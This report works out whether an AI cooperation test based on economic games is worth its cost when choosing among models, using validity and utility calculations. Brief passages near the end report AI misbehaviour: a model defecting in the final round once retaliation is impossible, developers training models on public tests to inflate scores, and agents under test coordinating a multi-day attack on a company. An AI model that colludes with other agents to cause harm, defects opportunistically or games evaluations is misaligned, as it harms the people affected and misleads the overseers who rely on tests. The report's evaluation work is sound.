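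Games record choices rather than self-descriptions, so these failures don't show how well games predict behaviour. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) has the best result for a test based on choices. It ranked the values that 28 models favoured in moral dilemmas, and the rankings for six values correlated significantly with the models' scores on HarmBench, a test of harmful behaviour. For example, models that gave privacy more weight tended to be safer, with a rank correlation of 0.51. However, with 28 models a correlation must exceed about 0.37 to be significant, so selecting the significant correlations tends to exaggerate their size.

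| Source | Predictor | Criterion | Models | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Six economic games | AI-judged project reports | 41 | Not reported |
| Contreras | Self-report, average of five traits | Human ratings | 25 | 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.18) |
| Contreras | Self-reported wordiness | Human ratings | 25 | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Personality questionnaire | Traits in agents' records | Up to 80 | Average size 0.11, none significant |
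| *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* | Weight given to privacy in dilemmas | HarmBench safety score | 28 | 0.51 (roughly 0.17 to 0.74) |

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites a study that found a much higher correlation, above 0.85. The study used a word-association test to measure how positive or negative a model's language tends to be, and compared the results with the sentiment of text the model wrote. The predictor and the criterion both measured sentiment in the model's output, so they were much more alike than an economic game and a research project are.

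*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) describes experiments that used prompts to make agents more or less agreeable. Prompting for low agreeableness had large effects, while prompting for more had little, probably because training had already made the models agreeable. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) summarises the results, reporting that disagreeable teams reached up to 66% fewer milestones in developing research ideas and that agreement in bargaining collapsed, but that highly structured coding work suffered less. A lack of cooperation can therefore damage a team's work. But a developer choosing among ordinary models would rarely meet one as hostile as a model told to be cold and harsh, so the correlation across real candidates could still be small.

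### How to obtain a validity coefficient

Kumar and colleagues have released their data, so an analyst could calculate the missing correlations. The analyst would average each model's results for each outcome over the same mix of tasks and budgets, then correlate these averages with each game score. The confidence intervals would be wide even if the 41 models were independent. If only the twelve model families are independent, an observed correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.33 to 0.75.

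The analyst would also need to find out how much the game scores improve predictions based on the benchmark scores a developer already has. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses a suitable design for a similar question. It compares predictions based on 18 capability measures with predictions that also use measures of a model's tendencies, and tests both on datasets left out of the fitting. To choose a new model, the analyst should leave out one model family at a time instead of datasets, predict its results from the other families, and see whether adding the game scores reduces the error.

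Kumar and colleagues measured the quality of reports, so a team that misled a client or used up another project's budget could still score well if its report was good. A developer worried about harm would need a new study that records such acts directly, in settings where agents deal with people or with other models instead of copies of themselves. Until such a study exists, a cooperation measure's validity for predicting harm is an assumption, and a developer should repeat its calculations with several values for it, including zero.

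## Working out what an AI cooperation test is worth

Suppose an operator has to choose one of five AI models for 100,000 tasks over the coming year. In each task, a small team of agents, all running on the chosen model, analyses a dataset and writes a short report, which a human reviewer then corrects. The operator can first give all five models a cooperation test for $5,000, and wants to know whether the test would earn back its cost.

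The criterion should be something the operator would pay for, and the operator would not pay for cooperativeness itself. Here the criterion is the average value of a model's reports, measured by how much of the reviewer's time they save. If a model one standard deviation better than average saves the reviewer an extra minute per report, and the reviewer costs $30 an hour, SDy is $0.50 per report.

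This SDy is the standard deviation of the five models' averages. Two reports by the same model may differ in value by several dollars, but choosing a different model doesn't reduce that variation. An operator that used the standard deviation of single reports instead could overstate the gain many times over.

The value should also be calculated after subtracting running costs, which can differ between models more than the quality of their work does. At the token prices that Kumar and colleagues charged their agent teams, the average research project cost about $0.03 with the cheapest of the 41 models and $0.79 with the most expensive. An operator can measure this cost after a few runs and doesn't need a test to forecast it.

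| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 5 models | Invented |
| Tasks | 100,000 | Invented |
| SDy | $0.50 a task | Invented |
| Cost of the test | $5,000 | Invented |
| Validity of the cooperation test | 0.30 | Invented |
| Validity of the capability score the operator already has | 0.25 | Invented |
| Validity of both scores together | 0.35 | Invented |
| Expected top score among five | 1.16 | Calculated |

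The validity coefficients are invented because Kumar and colleagues report no correlations between game scores and results.

### The best of a few candidates

Choosing one model out of five gives a selection ratio of 20%. The large-pool figure for that ratio is 1.40, but the best of only five candidates has an expected score of 1.16, so using 1.40 would overstate the gain by a fifth.

Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a formula for the expected score at any rank. For the top scorer among n candidates, it reduces to

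expected top score = n × ∫ x · Φ(x)^(n−1) · φ(x) dx

where φ and Φ are, as before, the height of the normal curve and the share of it below x. The term Φ(x)^(n−1) is the chance that all the other candidates score lower than x, and the n appears because any of the candidates could be the one on top. In R, this line returns 1.163 for five candidates:

```r
integrate(function(x) 5 * x * pnorm(x)^4 * dnorm(x), -Inf, Inf)
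```

| Candidates | Expected top score | Gain at r = 0.30, before costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | $8,500 |
| 3 | 0.85 | $12,700 |
| 5 | 1.16 | $17,400 |
| 10 | 1.54 | $23,100 |
| 20 | 1.87 | $28,000 |

Each extra candidate adds less than the one before. If the test costs $1,000 per model, the operator should test eight candidates, because the eighth raises the gain by about $1,070 and a ninth would add only about $920.

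The top scorer will usually not be the best model. In *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, Gwern simulated how often the candidate with the highest score on one measure also has the highest score on another. At a correlation of about 0.25, this happened 30% of the time with five candidates, compared with 20% by chance. The correlation has to be about 0.66 for the top scorer of five to have an even chance of being the best. Gwern warns against judging a selection method by this rate because it treats a close second as a complete failure, while an operator who picks a model nearly as good as the best one loses little.

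### The gain over a capability score

The gain over choosing at random is

100,000 × 0.30 × $0.50 × 1.163 = $17,400

or $12,400 after paying for the test. The break-even validity is $5,000 divided by $58,100 (the gain from a perfect test), or about 0.09. On these figures the test looks like an easy purchase.

But the operator would not choose at random without the test, because it already has a capability score with a validity of 0.25. The personnelSelectionUtility guide recommends reporting a comparison with random selection only as an upper bound. Adding the cooperation test raises the validity to 0.35, so only the extra 0.10, worth $5,800, is due to the test. After costs, the net gain is about $800.

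Even this depends on how much the capability and cooperation scores overlap. With the best weights, their combined validity would be 0.35 if they correlated about 0.25. If they correlated 0.50, it would be only 0.32, and the operator would lose about $800 by buying the test. Some overlap is likely, since Kumar and colleagues found that larger models tended to play closer to the outcome that was best for everyone.

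More than half the time, the operator would pay $5,000 for the test and choose the same model it would have chosen without it. With these inputs, the capability score correlates 0.71 with the best combination of the two scores. In Gwern's simulations, a slightly lower correlation, 0.66, gives an even chance that the same candidate ranks first on both measures.

### Trying other values for the validity

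The table shows the operator's net gain for true validities from −0.01 to 0.56, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.30 from a study of 41 independent models. The last column assumes the operator weights the two scores as if the test's validity were 0.30, because that is the operator's best estimate when it chooses.

| True validity of the test | Net gain over random choice | Net gain over the capability score |
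|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −$5,600 | −$12,200 |
| 0.10 | $800 | −$7,600 |
| 0.20 | $6,600 | −$3,400 |
| 0.30 | $12,400 | $800 |
| 0.56 | $27,600 | $11,800 |

A worthless test costs this operator far more than its price, because it leads the operator to pass over models with good capability scores. The test needs a true validity of at least 0.28 to pay for itself here, three times what it would need if the operator were otherwise choosing at random.

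In both columns, the gain rises in a straight line with the true validity, so the expected gain depends only on the average of the possible validities, weighted by how likely the operator thinks each one is. The operator therefore has no reason to reject the test just because the interval is wide, or to buy it just because the upper limit is high.

That average should probably be below 0.30, because most other tests of AI behaviour have predicted poorly. Suppose the operator expected a validity of 0.10 before seeing the study and gives that expectation the same weight as the study's 0.30. The average is then 0.20, and using the test loses the operator $3,400 compared with using the capability score alone. Reducing the cooperation score's weight to suit a validity of 0.20 would only cut the loss to about $2,800.

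### Using the published slopes

Kumar and colleagues do report slopes, which the operator can multiply by the expected top score without estimating SDy. Their most consistent result was that models that withdrew more in the O-Ring game produced worse reports. An operator relying on this would choose the model that withdraws least, and the formula would predict these gains on outcome scales from 0 to 1:

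| Outcome | Published slope (95% interval) | Predicted gain from the best of five | Gain if the operator used every predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.023 (−0.028 to −0.017) | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Quality | −0.162 (−0.176 to −0.148) | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Completeness | −0.232 (−0.254 to −0.210) | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The operator still needs to put a dollar value on accuracy. If it values a full point of accuracy at $2 a task (another invented figure), the gain is worth about $5,300, which just covers the cost of the test. The net result ranges from a loss of about $1,000 to a gain of about $1,500 across the slope's interval.

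The gains for quality and completeness cannot be right. A rise of 0.27 in completeness would mean nearly two more finished sections in a seven-section report. But the study's fit statistics imply that predictions of completeness from all the predictors together, including the ability benchmarks and the project conditions, have a standard deviation of only about 0.13. Choosing the best of five models by those predictions would therefore raise completeness by about 0.15, and choosing by one game score can't raise it by more.

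Each slope holds the other predictors constant, but the operator's candidates will differ on them. Suppose that models which withdraw one standard deviation less in the O-Ring game also give half a standard deviation more to their own group in the public goods game. The public goods slope for completeness is −0.268, so the extra giving lowers the predicted gain by 0.134, from 0.232 to about 0.10. To use the results properly, the operator would have to measure every predictor in the equation and rank the models on the full prediction.

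It would also have to standardise its scores with the mean and standard deviation of the 41 models in the study. If its own five candidates vary half as much in withdrawal as those models, the gain is half as large. Choosing the model that withdraws least could backfire in a pool of cautious models, since a group fails at the O-Ring game when everyone withdraws too little.

Even a correct slope might not apply to the operator's tasks. The study's equation allows for different average results on its four research problems but uses the same slope for each game score on all of them, so the study does not test whether the slopes differ between problems. The shared budget also seems to have mattered little. At the study's prices, a typical model spent about $0.15 on a project, while the smallest budget was $0.50, and budget size had almost no relationship with any of the outcomes. A slope estimated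 from projects with money to spare may be wrong for teams that have to ration a shared resource.

### Trying the models on the work itself

The main alternative to the test is a direct trial, in which the operator gives each model a few of its own tasks and compares the results. Kumar and colleagues present the games as a much more efficient screen, with median savings of 67-fold in time and 38-fold in tokens. But an operator needs about 20 passes through the six games to get a reliable profile. At their median of 1.5 minutes per pass, that takes half an hour, about as long as three research projects at 10.4 minutes each.

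To compare the two, the operator needs the validity of a direct trial. Let ρ be the share of the variance in single-task results that lies between models, with the rest being variation among tasks done by the same model. If the trial tasks are a fair sample of the real ones, the average result over k tasks has a validity of

√(kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

| Trial tasks per model | Project time per model | ρ = 3% | ρ = 10% | ρ = 30% |
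|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 31 minutes | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.7 hours | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 5.2 hours | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The games take half an hour per model and have a validity of perhaps 0.30. Three trial tasks have a higher validity unless ρ is below about 3%.

The study gives a rough idea of ρ. Characteristics of the models explain about a quarter of the variance in completeness. Even if each recorded result is an average of five runs, at least 6% of the variance in single runs must lie between models, which gives three trial tasks a validity of about 0.4. The same reasoning gives about 0.3 for accuracy. Both are low estimates, because they count only the differences between models that the study's predictors explain. So a direct trial does at least as well as games that take the same time and have a validity of 0.30, and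 nobody has shown that the games' validity is that high.

Suppose ρ is 10% and the operator tries each model on ten tasks. The trial is worth $42,200 more than choosing at random. If setting it up and marking 50 reports also costs $5,000, the net gain is $37,200, three times the net gain from the games. An eleventh task for each model would add about $940, so the operator should run it if producing and marking five more reports costs less than that, and should make the same comparison before adding any further task. Once the operator has the results of ten tasks, adding the games would raise the validity by only about 0.01, which is worth about $800.

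If the operator can tolerate early mistakes, it can do better still by using real work as the trial. It could divide the first 5,000 tasks equally among the five models and give the other 95,000 to whichever does best. A thousand tasks per model would identify the best one almost perfectly, for a gain of about $55,000.

The games make more sense when a direct trial is impractical, for example because a single task takes months or a failure during the trial could do damage. They can also help narrow a long list. If scores for 20 models are already published, taking the five highest scorers instead of five at random would raise the shortlist's expected value by about $18,200 at r = 0.30. The operator could then put those five through a trial. If the operator had to test all 20 models itself at $1,000 each, it would spend $20,000, more than the shortlisting is worth.

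A trial loses some of its advantage if its tasks are unlike the real ones. The operator should multiply the validity in the table by the correlation between models' true performance on the two kinds of task. If that correlation is 0.8, three trial tasks at ρ = 10% have a validity of 0.40 instead of 0.50.

### One model, many copies

Forecasting errors mostly cancel out when an employer hires 100 people, but not when an operator runs 100,000 tasks on one model, because the operator has made only one forecast. At r = 0.30, the top scorer of five has a 36% chance of being worse than an average model. Its expected advantage is worth $17,400 before costs, but the typical error around that figure is nearly $49,000. There is a 90% chance that the result will fall between a loss of about $63,000 and a gain of about $98,000. Spreading the work over 100 separately chosen workers with the same SDy would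 reduce the typical error to about $4,900.

Splitting the tasks between the two highest-scoring models would reduce the typical error by nearly a third if their errors were unrelated. It would also lower the expected gain by about $5,000, because the second-highest scorer is worse on average. Two models from the same developer may share weaknesses, in which case splitting the tasks would reduce the error less.

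Copies can also fail together on the same input. If 1% of workers have a certain flaw, a group of 100 hired separately will include about one who has it. If all the work runs on a single model, there is a 99% chance that no copy has the flaw and a 1% chance that every copy does. The expected number of faulty workers is the same, but the operator may be unable to survive a flaw in every copy. Average gain is then the wrong measure, and the operator should set a limit on the loss it can accept before it compares averages.

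### Few candidates, many of them related

The expected top score of 1.16 assumes that the five models are independent draws from the population in which the study measured the validity and SDy, but models from the same developer tend to be similar. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, for example, Anthropic's two small Haiku models cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. If the scores of any two candidates have a correlation of c, the operator should multiply the expected top score by √(1 − c). With c = 0.5, the expected top score falls from 1.16 to 0.82, and the gain over random choice falls from $17,400 to $12,300.

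Job applicants can practise for a test, but a developer can train a model on the test itself. The instructions for the games Kumar and colleagues used are public. Suppose one of the five developers trains its model on them and raises its score by two standard deviations without changing how it behaves at work. That model will rank first nearly four times in five, and the expected gain over random choice will fall by about half, to $8,600. The operator can make this harder by keeping its version of the games private and changing the payoffs and the stories around them. A model that has only learned the published games should score lower on the new ones.

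Cooperation can change sharply from one model version to the next, so the operator has to test again, and each test then covers fewer tasks. If the operator considers new models every three months, a $5,000 test applies to 25,000 tasks, and the validity it needs to break even against random choice rises from 0.09 to 0.34.

Retesting a model does not show that the test is still valid. Kumar and colleagues excluded frontier models, partly so that their AI judges would never score their own outputs. An operator choosing among the strongest models would therefore be assuming that the relationship holds outside the range in which anyone has measured it.

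An average score can also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in the last round. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round, then never cooperated in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. An operator whose tasks end in a final payment or settlement should score the last round separately.

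### When cooperation does harm

The calculations so far assume that a more cooperative model is worth more, which is wrong if the operator wants one agent to check another's work and report its mistakes, or wants agents to bid against each other. Agents can also cooperate to cause harm. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents under test coordinated a multi-day attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

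Suppose a joint breach by the agents would cost the operator $10 million. If the more cooperative model raises the chance of a breach by about 0.17 percentage points, the expected loss cancels the $17,400 gain. An ordinary validity study could not detect a difference that small. The operator should treat such harm as a separate criterion and assess it with the methods for rare failures, instead of assuming that a good cooperation score also means a low risk of joint breaches.

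### What to report

A reader should be able to redo the calculation from the report and see which figures came from evidence. This is the report for the worked example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Choose one model for 100,000 report-writing tasks over a year |
| Pool | Five models, with exact versions, test dates and developers |
| Criterion | Average value of a finished report in reviewer's time saved, less running costs |
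| Validity | 0.30, assumed; a study of 41 independent models would give an interval of −0.01 to 0.56 |
| Baseline | Capability score with an assumed validity of 0.25, or 0.35 with the cooperation test added |
| Value | SDy of $0.50 a task, assumed; net gain over the baseline of $800, ranging from −$12,200 to $11,800; upper bound of $12,400 over random choice |
| Break-even validity | 0.09 against random choice; 0.28 when added to the capability score |
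| Best alternative | Ten trial tasks per model, with a net gain over random choice of $37,200 if 10% of the variance lies between models |
| Uses the evidence does not support | Predicting harmful behaviour; ranking frontier models or untested versions; choosing agents to check or compete with one another |
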